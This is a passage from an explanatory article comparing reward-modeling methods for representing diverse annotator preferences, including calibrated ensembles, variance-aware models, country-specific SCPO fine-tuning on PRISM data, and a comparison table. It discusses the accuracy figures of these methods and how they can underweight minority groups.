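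The researchers trained eight such models on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Combining two to four was enough to match the annotators' split more closely than any single model that always picks a winner. This is easy to achieve, because always predicting a 50–50 split would also do it whenever fewer than 75% of annotators, on average, side with the majority. The averages were 63% for MultiPref and 74% for HelpSteer2. The better evidence is that the models in each ensemble ranked new responses differently.

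An ensemble can be well calibrated overall and still omit a small group. If 5% of annotators hold a distinctive view, leaving it out changes the predicted share by at most five percentage points, so the squared error is at most 0.0025. Halpern and colleagues also show how an ensemble can drop models that disagree unusually often with the population and stay nearly as well calibrated. They intend this to exclude extreme views, but it could also exclude a small group with ordinary needs.

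Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, estimate an average score and a spread for each response. Pairwise labels can't determine both, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers fix the scale by having another reward model or an AI judge mark whether each response passes a low and a high quality threshold. A wide spread could show a developer that people disagree about the grant answer, but not that low-income students are the ones who want it.

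### A test on real annotators

Oh and colleagues used PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started with a reward model trained on broad preference data and fine-tuned a copy for each country. Their method, SCPO, changes this in two ways. It drops labels that the original model already predicts, and it gives each remaining label a weight of

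(odds that the original model gives to the annotator's choice)^(1/β), capped at 1.

With β = 1, a choice with a 24% probability under the original model gets a weight of 0.32, and one with a 5% probability gets 0.05. The aim is to learn subtle cultural differences without copying errors or extreme views. As with reliability weighting, stronger disagreement counts for less. The weight ignores how many people in the country made the same choice, so when 100 people consistently dissent, each of their labels is down-weighted as much as a single odd label would be.

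With an older, smaller reward model, average accuracy across the seven countries was 58.6% before fine-tuning, 62.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 63.4% with the tuned version of SCPO. With the newer Tülu 3 model, accuracy was 62.6% before fine-tuning, 62.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 63.0% with the best version of SCPO. The results are unstable. In Mexico, for example, SCPO raised accuracy from 52% to as much as 68% with the first model, but only to 54% with the second. The researchers kept 15% of each country's participants for testing, so a country with 30 participants would have four or five test users.

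Oh and colleagues also tested the methods on the pairs where a country's annotators had contradicted the original model. With the older model, ordinary fine-tuning predicted the annotators' choice on 27% of these pairs, and the versions of SCPO on 18–41%. They don't treat a higher figure as necessarily better, because some of the contradictions are noise. But these pairs also contain the country's distinctive preferences, and without repeated labels nobody can tell how many of the contradictions are noise.

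### The three families compared

None of these experiments includes a credibility weight or a full hierarchical model as a baseline, so the table compares how the methods work rather than their accuracy.

| Method | Group labels needed | With about a dozen labels | Uncertainty reported | Also sets how much the group counts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility | Yes | Moves the estimate toward the wider one, by an amount that depends on τ² | Expected squared error | No |
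| Hierarchical Bayes | Yes, for group estimates | Does the same, with the prior on τ mattering more when groups are few | Full posterior distribution | No |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Yes, or annotator identities for clustering | Fits the group alone | None | Yes, by favouring the worst-off group |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Yes | Fits the group's feature weights without a pull toward the average | One allowance, the same for every group | Yes, by favouring the worst-off group |
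| PAFO | In training only | Starts from the general model; the pull depends on training | None | Partly, by aiming to leave no group worse off |
| SCPO | Yes | Starts from the general model and discounts strong disagreement | None | No, each country gets its own model |
| Reward bases with a jury | Annotator identities; groups only to allocate seats | Fits a few weights per person, pulled toward indifference | None for each juror | Yes, through seats and the voting rule |
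| Calibrated ensemble | No, but several labels per comparison | May leave the group out | The split among annotators, not sampling error | Yes, by share of annotators |
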